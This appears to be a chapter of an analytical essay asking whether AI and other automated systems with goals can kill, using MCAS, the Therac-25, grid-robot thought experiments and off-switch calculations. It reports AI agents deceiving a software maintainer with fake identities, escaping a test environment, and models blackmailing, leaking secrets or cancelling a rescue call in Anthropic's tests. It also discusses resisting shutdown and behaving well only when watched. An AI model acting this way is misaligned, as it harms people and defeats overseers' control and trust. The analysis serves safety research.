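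Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each task and relatively few trials per model, and another language model judged the simulated runs. Their figures count refusals, not completed harms, and a robot that attempts a dangerous task may fail. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a separate test in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a different real arm. The model refused none of 15 hazardous trials but completed the harm in only 4.

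For premise 2, the experiment's setup matters more than the exact refusal rates. The same model produced only words when it answered a request in text, but could move a can when it was connected to an arm. The difference came from the connection, since nobody had changed the model or given it new goals of its own.

### From output to other software

A model can operate a motor indirectly by sending instructions to the software that controls it. In water systems, for example, small computers called programmable logic controllers read sensors and automatically adjust pumps and valves. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026) compares them to household thermostats. Workers can monitor and command these controllers remotely, which saves trips to distant sites but also gives intruders a way in.

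Laboratories can work in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm, connected the language model GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots carry out experiments ordered through software. The goal was to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The system tested more than 36,000 different reactions over six rounds.

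The preprint *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the project cut the cost per gram of protein by 40 per cent compared with the best previous result, and increased protein per litre by 27 per cent. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions that AI was not responsible for all of the gains by itself. Even so, text from a language model caused robots to run thousands of real reactions.

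OpenAI and Ginkgo built that connection on purpose. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy, tested whether AI models could find connections to machinery for themselves. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes the tests, run in an isolated laboratory laid out like a factory. The operators told the models which parts of the network they were allowed to access and gave them general directions, but no technical documents. A person had to approve any step that would have a physical effect.

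The models achieved their aims in all eight scenarios. In one, they found a robot arm and moved it within minutes. When they tried to alter the control room's screens and changed the wrong version of the display, they found which version the operators were using and changed that instead. But some safeguards worked. In one test, the models couldn't start a motor remotely because it was set to local control. These are a consultancy's preliminary findings from its own laboratory, and they don't show how often such an attempt would succeed in a working factory.

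### From output to people

A system that can't do something itself may be able to persuade a person to do it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a case of this in August 2026.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents had to solve a security puzzle, such as finding a protected piece of data, inside a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents access to the live internet so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

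In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Only the project's maintainers could approve the change, so the agent created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

Like chess, the puzzle had a solution inside a simulation. But the agents, like the drone that had learned chess, could also act outside it. According to AISI, they acted as they did to complete the task, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the puzzle without going beyond the intended limits. In others, the agent went beyond those limits even though it had the instructions for solving the puzzle as intended.

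AISI can't yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere. But the case shows that an agent pursuing a goal in a simulation can try to get a real person to act for it. It is much weaker evidence that such an agent can cause physical effects, because the maintainer said no. If the maintainer had said yes, any physical effects would have depended on who installed the software and what their computers controlled. Most examples of people acting on a machine's output are more ordinary, such as drivers following a navigation program.

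### Whether a system without a body is harmless

Some people argue that an AI can't hurt anyone because it has no body. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) answers that a system with internet access can easily affect the world by hiring people, spending digital currency, controlling networked devices or even ordering DNA. Sienicki and Sienicki answer the same objection more cautiously, saying that the physical consequences depend on what a system's interfaces allow it to do.

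An AI doesn't need a body to have physical effects, but such effects aren't always easy to achieve. GPT-5 had no body of its own when it ordered thousands of laboratory reactions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* (2026) describes a less successful case, an attack on a Mexican water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. The attackers used Claude and GPT models to help plan and carry it out. They broke into the utility's ordinary computer systems but failed to get into the ones that control its equipment.

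Knowing how to cause physical damage can be harder than getting in. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that sending a command to an industrial controller is easy, but that few attackers know which commands will damage the machinery. Its main example is an Israeli food producer where an intruder used an understanding of refrigeration to force valves to stay open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. The company that handled the response blamed a group directed by Iran, not an AI, but software can also send commands to valves.

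Language models may help with that too. The attackers in Mexico seemed to have no previous experience with industrial control systems, and they used Claude to analyse technical documents about the utility's equipment. This didn't get them into the controls, but it means that utilities can now rely less on attackers lacking expertise.

The argument from having no body holds for the chess program that plays alone all night, because nothing and nobody uses its output. But people rarely pay for a system like that. They want directions they can follow, code they can run or a laboratory that orders its own experiments, so they connect the system's output to something that can act on it.

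## Whether physical effects mean that a system can kill

A system whose output reaches a motor, a valve or a person may well have physical effects, but most physical effects don't kill anyone. The numbered argument links physical effects to killing with premise 3, that physical effects can kill.

If the claim that physical effects can kill means that *some* of them can, it is true, but it doesn't follow that every system with physical effects can kill. All tea is liquid and some liquids are poisonous, but that doesn't make tea poisonous. Likewise, even if every system with a goal can move something, and some movements kill people, it may be that none of those systems can make a deadly movement.

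If every physical effect can kill, then any system with physical effects can kill. But the premise is true only in the weak sense in which even a thermostat can kill, and that gives no reason to worry about one machine more than another.

### What makes a movement deadly

A moving object's kinetic energy depends on its mass *m* and its speed *v*:

E = ½*mv*²

A 3 kg cleaning robot moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.14 joules of kinetic energy. A 1,500 kg car moving at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) has about 169,000 joules, more than a million times as much. The robot could bump into people's ankles repeatedly without injuring anyone, but the car can kill a pedestrian in a single collision.

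But a machine doesn't have to supply the deadly energy itself. If the robot trips a 70 kg man at the top of the stairs and he falls three metres, gravity supplies about 2,000 joules. Pulling a pistol's trigger takes less than one joule, but the bullet leaves with several hundred. A signal that opens a valve can also release far more energy than it carries. A system can also kill by cutting off something people need, such as the heat in an incubator.

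The effect also has to reach somebody. The same car endangers no pedestrians on an empty test track, and on a busy street a driver who brakes in time can keep it from hitting anyone. So to show that a system can kill in its present setting, someone has to add three conditions to the numbered argument:

- The system controls enough energy to kill, or has enough leverage over energy or supplies that come from elsewhere.
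- There are people within reach.
- No working check, such as a brake, a cut-off switch or an attentive operator, stops the effect in time.

Sienicki and Sienicki set a similar standard for harm that an AI's own decisions cause, but add that the system does not have to persist or outwit anybody, because one brief action can have lasting consequences.

None of these conditions mentions a goal.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

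In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed their noses down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash, describes how the software worked.

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. If the measured angle passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots call the stabiliser's setting the trim.

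Three features of the design mattered in the crashes:

- The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.
- Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with a switch on the control wheel, but this only reset it. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again. The design relied on pilots trimming all the way back to neutral each time.
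- On other 737s, a pilot who pulls back on the control column stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. As its nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. About two minutes later, the left sensor read an angle of 18 degrees and the right one read −3 degrees.

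After the crew raised the flaps for the last time, MCAS activated 26 times in less than six and a half minutes. Each time, the pilots trimmed the nose back up, and MCAS pushed the nose down again, usually about five seconds after they released the switch. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed and then read it aloud, and air traffic controllers kept giving the crew new headings.

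For more than five minutes, the captain kept the trim roughly where it needed to be, with recorded settings between 4.5 and 6.3 units. A lower setting means that the stabiliser pushes the nose further down. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The trim was at 5.4 units when the final minute began.

| Time (UTC) | What moved the stabiliser | For how long | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
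| 23:31:00 | MCAS | 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:08 | First officer | 1 second | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS | 3 seconds | 2.9 |
| 23:31:17 | First officer, in two presses | 5 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS | 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:36 | First officer | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | MCAS | 4 seconds | 0.3 |

By then the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds (about 42 kilograms) of force. At 23:31:46 he trimmed up for two more seconds, but the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. MCAS activated again at 23:31:53, the flight recorder stopped a second later, and everyone on board died.

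The software controlled only an electric motor, but that motor moved the stabiliser of an airliner with 189 people inside. The pilots could have stopped it by using either of two switches between them to cut the motor's power, but the stabiliser kept moving until the end of the flight, so neither pilot can have done so.

Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, the left sensor began giving false readings ten seconds after the nose came up for take-off. The crew found it harder and harder to counter MCAS with the control columns or the trim switches, and eventually they couldn't. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

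Werfelman (2023) reports in *Uncommanded Inputs* that Ethiopian investigators gave MCAS's "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs as the probable cause of the crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that their report omitted evidence about why the sensor failed. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane.

The two crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died while recovering bodies from the first. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, attributes the crashes to a chain of human failures. Boeing's engineers made faulty technical assumptions, its managers weren't open about the aircraft, pilots didn't know about MCAS, and the Federal Aviation Administration supervised Boeing far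 too loosely. According to the NTSB, Boeing had given airlines information about MCAS before the second crash, that of flight 302, but this didn't prevent it.

### Whether MCAS had a goal

A writer on an AI safety forum suggested thinking of MCAS as a small, specialised AI that fought its human handlers to reach its goal. He contrasted it with a car's cruise control, which switches off as soon as the driver brakes, and said MCAS lacked *corrigibility*, the readiness of a system to let people correct it. Another writer on the forum took nearly the opposite view, treating MCAS as a well-aligned system that was trying to do just what its designers wanted but was getting false information about the world.

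With a working sensor, MCAS resembles the metal-strip thermostat. It pushes the nose down when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold and returns the stabiliser to its original position once the angle has fallen. So it has an implicit goal of keeping the angle below the threshold. It has no explicit goal, because it never predicts the effect of moving the stabiliser or compares it with the effects of other actions.

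On flight 610, the two sensors disagreed by 21 degrees. If the left one read that much too high throughout the flight, its reading could fall below the threshold only once the true angle was about 21 degrees below it. Like a torpedo following a decoy, MCAS was responding to a signal that no longer matched what its makers cared about.

MCAS didn't resist the pilots. It contained nothing that represented a pilot, and the regular gaps between its activations came from a timer. MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so it stayed off when the crew lowered them for about two minutes. It could not raise the flaps or stop the pilots from cutting the motor's power. Someone who assumed that MCAS wanted to keep the nose down would have wrongly expected it to try to raise the flaps. The comparison with cruise control still identifies a real design fault, which is that the reset lasts only five seconds.

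The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, killed patients even though it had no goal, explicit or implicit, that could explain their deaths. It could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a far stronger beam at a metal target between the beam and the patient. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the software could leave the beam at full strength with no target in the way. Earlier models had hardware safeguards against this, but the Therac-25 relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, several of whom died.

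The machine had no goal of delivering an overdose, since an operator who typed slowly would never have triggered this fault. A machine without goals can therefore still be harmful, but the ability to move matter isn't enough to make it able to kill. The danger also depends on what the machine controls, who is nearby and what can stop it.

### What a goal adds

A system that plans towards a goal can choose between methods, keep trying when one fails, and adapt to obstacles. MCAS also acted repeatedly, but it had only one method and never changed it.

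A different autopilot might represent the goal of keeping the measured angle low and plan how to achieve it. If the pilot trimmed the nose up, this autopilot might use another control surface to bring the nose back down. If it predicted that the pilot would cut the power to the trim motor, it might first move the stabiliser as far as possible. With the same faulty sensor, it could be deadlier than MCAS because it might get around the pilot's last way of stopping it.

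Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that something aiming for the wrong state of the world is much more dangerous than something that only does incidental damage. He starts with Deep Blue, which aims for checkmate, then imagines an AI assistant with a web browser and some access to its user's bank account. The user asks it for a great television at a great price. Its possible "moves" include emailing sellers, deceiving them, and writing code that exploits a security flaw. It could do these things without malice, as steps in a plan to get the television.

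The record so far doesn't show that systems with aims do more harm than systems without them. MCAS killed 346 people, though the harm it did was only incidental, while AISI found no real-world harm from the agents that tried to deceive a software maintainer in its tests. But only MCAS controlled airliners. Karnofsky's contrast makes more sense as a claim about two systems that control the same things, and about what happens once people try to stop them. MCAS, for example, did nothing to keep the 737 MAX flying when authorities grounded it.

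The coffee-fetching robot shows how a harmless goal can create a reason to defeat a check. Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula for when an action has instrumental value. For a policy π, they define

V(π | *h*) = E[U | *h*]

where *h* is what has happened so far, U is a score for how things turn out, and E is the average over what might happen if the system follows π. One action has more instrumental value than another if starting with it gives a higher V, assuming that the system carries on in the same way afterwards.

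If only the coffee counts, V is the probability of getting it. Suppose the robot succeeds 99 per cent of the time when it isn't switched off, and its owner switches it off on one trip in ten. If it leaves the switch alone, V is 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. If it disables the switch before setting off, V is 0.99, so disabling the switch scores higher. But if tampering with the switch broke the robot one time in five, V would fall to 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79, and leaving the switch alone would score higher.

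So an instrumental goal depends on the drawbacks and alternatives as well as the final goal. The robot would also gain nothing from staying on if it had already delivered the coffee, or if another robot could take over. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same reasoning to resources. Having more options can't lower the best score a system could achieve, as long as acquiring them uses up nothing and changes nothing else. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and may provoke opposition.

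Anyone who argues from instrumental goals has to say what measure the system uses to choose its actions and explain why that measure is relevant to the actual system. The calculation about the switch applies to a robot that plans by estimating its chance of getting coffee, but not to MCAS, which has no such measure. Applying it to a large trained network would require evidence about how the network chooses its actions.

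Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction about a mathematical result by Turner and colleagues, which shows that, in certain kinds of environment, the best policies for many different goals tend to keep options open. The result is about the best policies, which a trained system may not find or follow.

### Whether self-preservation comes only from evolution

In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects the idea that machines will come to protect themselves just because they have goals. He traces this idea, as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* does, to people's experience of animals, which evolved to stay alive. A chess program plays to win but won't resist if someone unplugs it one move before checkmate. He adds that chatbots don't mind if a user stops them halfway through an answer.

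Boudry also discusses a simulation in which Claude, acting as a company's email agent, threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled a plan to replace it. Boudry thinks the model was continuing a story in which every detail pointed towards blackmail. Even so, he wouldn't give current agents free access to anyone's email or bank account, because they are unpredictable.

His solution is to make goals conditional. An AI should pursue its objective only while it is running and subject to further instructions, and makers could add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces its reward to zero.

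The coffee calculation supports part of this. If being switched off scores 0.99, the same as the robot's chance of success when left alone, the robot gains nothing by disabling the switch. So a goal doesn't always lead to self-preservation. But the makers have to set the score for being switched off correctly. If it is only 0.5, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.891 + 0.05, or about 0.94, and the robot does better by disabling it, which is worth 0.99. If the score is 1, the robot does best by getting its owner to switch it off immediately.

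A rule against resistance would remove the incentive for anything the makers count as resistance, but it might not cover a robot that chose a route where its owner couldn't reach it.

Boudry's solution also assumes that people write an AI's goals, but companies mostly train their systems. Cold Takes explains how training could reward something other than what the makers intended. Suppose a person rates an AI's answers to 100 questions but is mistaken about three of them. An AI that always answers truthfully gets 97 good ratings, while one that works out what the rater believes gets 100. Similarly, if raters punish every attempt to avoid shutdown that they notice, training may teach a system not to resist, or merely not to resist where they would notice. Karnofsky's forecast that disaster is likely by default applies only if developers take no specific measures against this.

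The chess program is a weak comparison because it can only make chess moves, while an agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to affect whether it stays on.

Some of Boudry's readers raised this in comments on his blog. They cited a July 2026 attack in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader said the agents had in effect protected themselves by stealing passwords and moving their operations between services to avoid detection. Boudry answered that he knew of no evidence that the agents had resisted once Hugging Face's security team stepped in, or that they cared about anything beyond their task.

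That is a fair reading of the incident, but a system can have an instrumental goal without caring about anything beyond its task. The coffee robot disables its off switch only so that it can get the coffee. Boudry accepts that a system could learn to imitate human self-preservation from its training data, and that the result might be "behaviorally indistinguishable" from real self-preservation. He supports strict limits on agents that work for long periods without proper safeguards. People trying to switch off an agent that resisted would face the same problem whether the resistance came from imitation, calculation or instinct.

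### When people supply the goals

Another of Boudry's readers asked what would happen if criminals used AI to cause harm. An essay on an effective altruism forum uses the same worry to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without having goals of its own.

The essay responds to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues that AI becomes an existential danger when it combines advanced abilities, planning towards objectives, and an understanding of what it could gain from power over people. According to the essay, only the abilities have to be in the machine. A person or an institution could do the planning, decide when to act, and protect the machine from interference. For example, an intelligence agency might direct a system that excels at breaking into networks but never chooses a target. The essay compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges,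 which had no goals except those of the people who built and used it.

One objection is that the person and the machine together still have all three of Carlsmith's properties. The essay accepts this but argues that it still matters in practice whether the machine has all three by itself. A machine with these abilities may be built years before one that plans for itself. People who direct a machine have to communicate with it and acquire resources, which others may notice. They can also direct only a limited number of machines at once.

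The argument shows that an AI without goals can be part of a catastrophe, but the catastrophe still involves goals. The argument also needs evidence of how much the AI adds. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that claims about AI making a harmful user more capable require a comparison with what that user could do without it. Stuxnet shows that skilled people with years to prepare can sabotage machinery without modern AI, so the evidence would have to show how much less skill and time they would need with it.

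### When machinery has needs but no goals

A different argument predicts human extinction from what machines need in order to keep existing, whatever goals they have. Its defenders call it *substrate-needs convergence*. It concerns a future in which machines maintain and replace all their own parts without human help. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Every part wears out, so the machines have to keep producing new parts, and their hardware and software change as they do.
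2. Some changes happen to have side effects that help to produce more of the same parts or software. These changes become more common over time, even if no system planned them.
3. Making and running hardware involves conditions, such as extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, that people can't survive.

Therefore, the machines gradually turn the Earth into a place where people can't live.

Defenders argue that safety checks wouldn't prevent this, because the changes that spread would be the ones the checks missed. They also doubt that the machines would keep people around for mutual benefit, since machines could do everything they needed more efficiently themselves. One estimate is that the process would take less than 500 years.

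A critic in the comments found this valuable as a scenario but denied that it proved extinction was inevitable. He said that machines could use the rest of the Solar System, and that different forms of life have sometimes evolved to depend on each other. Machines haven't evolved to care about people as children have, but alignment research aims to give them similar traits by design. He added that people and societies often resist dangerous incentives for generations.

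A defender of the argument replied that even if many machines left the Earth, enough would stay to end civilisation. This assumes that the controls on the remaining machines would fail, which is the point in dispute. If a check missed a few changes, they wouldn't necessarily add up to a deadly climate. That depends on how many get through, how much each one does and whether anyone reverses the effects. The defenders give reasons why selection might work faster on machines than on animals, such as how quickly a new part can be made, but these reasons aren't enough to derive a figure of 500 years.

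Boudry partly supports this argument, though he disagrees with the defenders of substrate-needs convergence about almost everything else. In Human Progress, he accepts that AI systems that copied themselves outside human control could go through millions of rounds of selection and become as hard to get rid of as weeds, so he thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI. Both he and the defenders locate this danger in machines that reproduce without people. Chip factories still need people to build, supply and repair them.

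## Whether an implicit goal is as dangerous as an explicit one

The MCAS crashes show that an implicit goal can be deadly, but they don't show whether an explicit one would be worse. A fair comparison needs two machines that control the same things and differ only in whether they represent their goal.

### Two robots on a grid

Suppose a warehouse floor is a five-by-five grid of squares. Two robots of the same weight and speed carry parcels from the bottom left corner to a loading bay in the top right corner. They move one square at a time, so the shortest trip takes four moves to the right and four up. There are 70 shortest routes, because those eight moves can come in 70 different orders.

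One robot uses a table with an entry for each square. Training adjusted the entries until the robot stopped wasting moves. Every entry in the four left-hand columns is "right". The entries in the last column are "up", except in the corner, where the entry is "stop". The robot looks up the square it is on, follows the entry and repeats.

The other robot is a planner. It stores the position of the corner as its target, keeps a map of the floor, compares routes and takes the shortest. If several routes are equally short, it goes right first.

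In training the floor is always clear, and nobody watching could tell the robots apart. Both go along the bottom row and then up the last column. If a trainer moves either robot to another square, it still gets to the corner, and by the same route. So the table robot has an implicit goal of reaching the corner, and the planner has an explicit one.

Suppose a person stops in the middle of the bottom row. The table robot drives into them, because nothing in its table depends on where people are. What the planner does depends on its map and on how it scores routes. If its sensors mark the person's square as blocked, it goes around them without taking a longer route, because 55 of the 70 shortest routes avoid that square. If its map shows only walls, it hits the person too. It could also hit a person it has detected, if it predicts that they will give way and its score counts only moves. The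 route along the bottom row then ties with the other shortest routes, and the planner takes it because it prefers going right.

Later, a technician starts work in the loading bay. An operator shuts a gate across the last column, between the second and third rows, to keep the robots away. The table robot drives up to the gate and pushes until its battery runs out or somebody switches it off. It may damage the gate or its own motor, but the technician is safe as long as the gate holds. The planner goes around the gate by moving one square left, one up and one right. This adds two moves to its trip, and it still reaches the loading bay, where the technician is working.

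The planner goes round the gate just as it would go round a fallen box, with no hostility towards the operator. If the gate had closed off the whole floor, the planner would have been stuck too, because it can only move between squares. A planner that could also send commands to the gate might have opened it.

Finally, the company moves the loading bay to the top left corner. Someone can redirect the planner by changing its stored target. To make the table robot take the shortest route to the new bay from every square, someone has to change 21 of its 25 entries. If nobody updates the robots, both will keep leaving parcels in the old corner, perhaps in front of a fire exit.

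The planner is therefore safer than the table robot when somebody is standing in the way, if its score makes it avoid people, but it is more dangerous when somebody is trying to stop it.

### When the behaviour is the same

One argument for equal danger is that a machine harms people only through its behaviour. A robot that knocks someone over hurts them just as much whether or not it has a target stored in its memory. If two machines would do the same thing in every situation, each can do whatever harm the other can.

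This is correct, but the two robots behaved alike only while the floor was clear. A table could match the planner more closely if it had an entry for every combination of robot position and blocked squares. The robot can be in 25 positions, and each of the other 24 squares can be free or blocked, so the table would need 25 × 2²⁴ entries, or about 420 million. A robot using that table would get around obstacles as well as the planner does, and would be just as hard to keep away from the technician.

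Nobody would write such a table by hand, but a neural network can behave like a very large one without storing each entry separately. A network trained on enough blocked floors might learn to get around obstacles without representing where it is going. The wider the range of situations in training, the less reason there is to think an implicit goal is safer than an explicit one.

### A text predictor that writes a plan

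A system without goals may also produce something that has them. In the 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac imagines a language model that only predicts text. It has no wants and no memory between answers, and it can't plan further ahead than a person could in about ten seconds. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paper clips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would prompt it for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each one, and then run all the code.

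In the story, the owner reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the owner had run it. The code might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders for paper clips. Or one run of the model might have suggested improving the program, for example by recording what the other runs had already tried. The improved program would have requested more improvements, and so on, until a mass of programs was pursuing paper clips by every available means, even though the model was still only predicting text.

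Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from a model's skill at finding answers that work, because some of those answers are dangerous. Forbidding one kind of answer doesn't help much. When the owner forbids the model to call itself, its output suggests getting another model to write the program. When the owner asks only for advice about a paper clip factory, its answers help to invent self-replicating machines.

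The step from a few lines of code to a self-improving swarm is the weakest part of the story, since Veedrac offers no evidence that it would work. The essay is also less relevant to implicit goals than it seems, because the program in it has an explicit goal. The program's text includes the aim of getting as many paper clips as possible by tomorrow, and the program sends that aim to the model with every request. The danger is that someone could inspect the model, correctly find no goals in it, and still run a program that has one.

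Veedrac admits that a plan from a model without goals is easier to turn down, because the model isn't trying to get anyone to accept it. This protected people better in 2022 than it does now, because people now let coding agents run the commands they write.

### What happens in new situations

An explicit goal may be more dangerous because a planner can find new ways to reach it in a new situation, while a fixed policy usually fails there. For example, the table robot got no further than the gate, and the blue-minimising robot wasted its laser on holograms.

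This kind of failure protects people from harms that take several steps or that somebody is trying to prevent, but not from harms that take one step, such as driving into somebody. An explicit goal therefore adds most to the danger when people have the time and means to react.

Some trained networks stay skilful in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, as Hubinger and colleagues had imagined with their maze of red doors. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Researchers demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the network still jumped over the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

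The networks were tiny compared with today's models, so the experiments matter now mainly as an early demonstration. Observers couldn't tell from watching the game whether the network represented the end of the level or had just learned to keep going right.

### How training favours goals that nobody wrote down

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025 by Mallen and Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a more recent account of where such goals come from. On this account, training strengthens the patterns of thought that led to behaviour that scored well, so we should expect an AI to have patterns that lead to behaviour that gets those same patterns strengthened.

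People have made very different predictions about what will motivate powerful AI systems. Some expect them to pursue reward for its own sake. Others think reward gives a system a mixture of habits, each for its own context. Still others think a system could end up with almost any long-term goal. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that all these predictions are justified in the same way, by arguing that an AI with the predicted motivations would score well in training.

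On the warehouse floor, for example, a robot might learn to "go right, then up", to "reach the loading bay", to "earn the reward", or to "do what the trainers want until they stop checking". When the floor is clear, all four lead to the same eight moves, so each gets the same credit.

In a toy model, suppose each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by its success rate. Wandering at random soon loses almost all its influence, but two patterns that always succeed keep the same influence relative to each other. Now suppose the trainers move the loading bay in one round out of every hundred, and "go right, then up" fails in those rounds. Its success rate is then 0.99, and 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. After 1,000 rounds, its influence relative to "reach the loading bay", which still always succeeds, has fallen by a factor of about 23,000.

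Trainers can tell two goals apart by finding situations where they lead to different behaviour. This works for the loading bay, but it can't distinguish the goal of doing what the trainers want from the goal of doing so only while they are checking, because those differ only when nobody is checking.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, says that the same behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes afterwards, depending on what motivated it. In a related discussion, one participant expected an AI that wants high scores to behave after training much as it did before. An AI that behaved well only to gain influence would be close to the worst case. The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out an important factor, the effect of an AI reflecting on its own motivations. The model shows that several goals fit the same training, so it can't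 by itself predict which one a system will have.

A goal that nobody intended isn't always dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such goals to hunger. Evolution made people care a great deal about food, but food is now fairly cheap, so hunger is easy to satisfy. Similarly, if an AI wants something harmless, developers could simply provide it. The danger arises when developers create a situation where the AI's best way to get what it wants is to evade their control.

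### Goals that are hard to find and correct

Before developers can satisfy or correct a goal, they have to know what it is. They can read the planner's stored target and change it. They can also work out where the table robot is going by following its 25 entries, but they couldn't do that with 420 million entries or with the weights of a large neural network.

People can read a language model's instructions, but these are only one influence on what the system does. *How to Count AIs* argues that an AI's ultimate objectives come from its training, prompts and accumulated memories, a mixture “that no human fully controls or observes.” *From personas to intentions* proposes working backwards from a model's behaviour, explanations and internal workings to the principles it follows in practice. Researchers would probably have to do this one behaviour at a time.

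A language model may also have explicit and implicit goals that conflict. In an online discussion of whether AI systems will rethink their goals, one researcher argued that an agent can have a goal expressed in words and act on it while the tendencies in its weights favor a different one. For example, an agent might treat "solve this coding problem" as its main goal because its developers keep repeating it in the prompt. Later, it might find a reason to think its goal is something else and start acting on that.

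Another participant doubted that this would happen to a model's most basic tendencies. People can ask themselves why they get thirsty, but they can't decide not to be thirsty. Developers have put an enormous amount of compute into making models follow instructions, so a model may be equally unable to reason its way out of following them.

The researcher replied that hunger strikers have done something similar. They started with drives that kept them alive, reasoned about what mattered to them, and adopted a goal that some of them died for. The other participant had already pointed out that such people don't stop being thirsty. Both points can be true, because a drive can persist without determining what someone does.

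A developer therefore can't safely infer a system's implicit goals from its explicit ones, or the reverse. Rewriting the prompt changes the explicit goal but not the weights. A system trained to follow instructions may still be able to reason its way to a different interpretation of their purpose.

### Models that chose blackmail

The simulation in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair comes from tests that Anthropic, Claude's developer, published in June 2025. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how the researchers put 16 leading models from several companies into simulated offices, where the models could read archived company email, send messages and run commands. The researchers varied what they told each model about its goals.

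In the blackmail scenario, the model could read about the affair and the executive's plan to replace the model in the archive. In some runs, the model was given a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry, but wasn't told to put that goal above everything else. In others, it was given no goal and was told that its replacement would be more capable and have the same goals.

In the espionage scenario, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's stated goal, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. Nobody threatened the model, and the researchers made clear that it would not be replaced for refusing and that leaking the plans wouldn't improve its position.

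In the lethal scenario, the executive, Kyle, was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. The model could cancel the automatic call for help.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Blackmail, under threat of replacement | 79% to 96% of runs across five models from five companies |
| Espionage, with a goal conflict and no threat | From 4% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) to 99% or 100% (several models) |
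| Cancelling the call for help | About 60% on average, 94% for DeepSeek-R1, never for Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Control prompts for blackmail and espionage | No harmful acts, except one leak in 100 samples from Llama 4 Maverick |

Salib reports high rates of misconduct with and without a stated goal. The espionage runs suggest that a conflict over an explicit goal can be enough to cause harm without any threat. It seems that a threat can also be enough when the prompt states no goal, though something in the model's weights must have contributed in those runs. This may have been a tendency to avoid replacement or, as Boudry argues, a habit of continuing the story that the emails seemed to tell.

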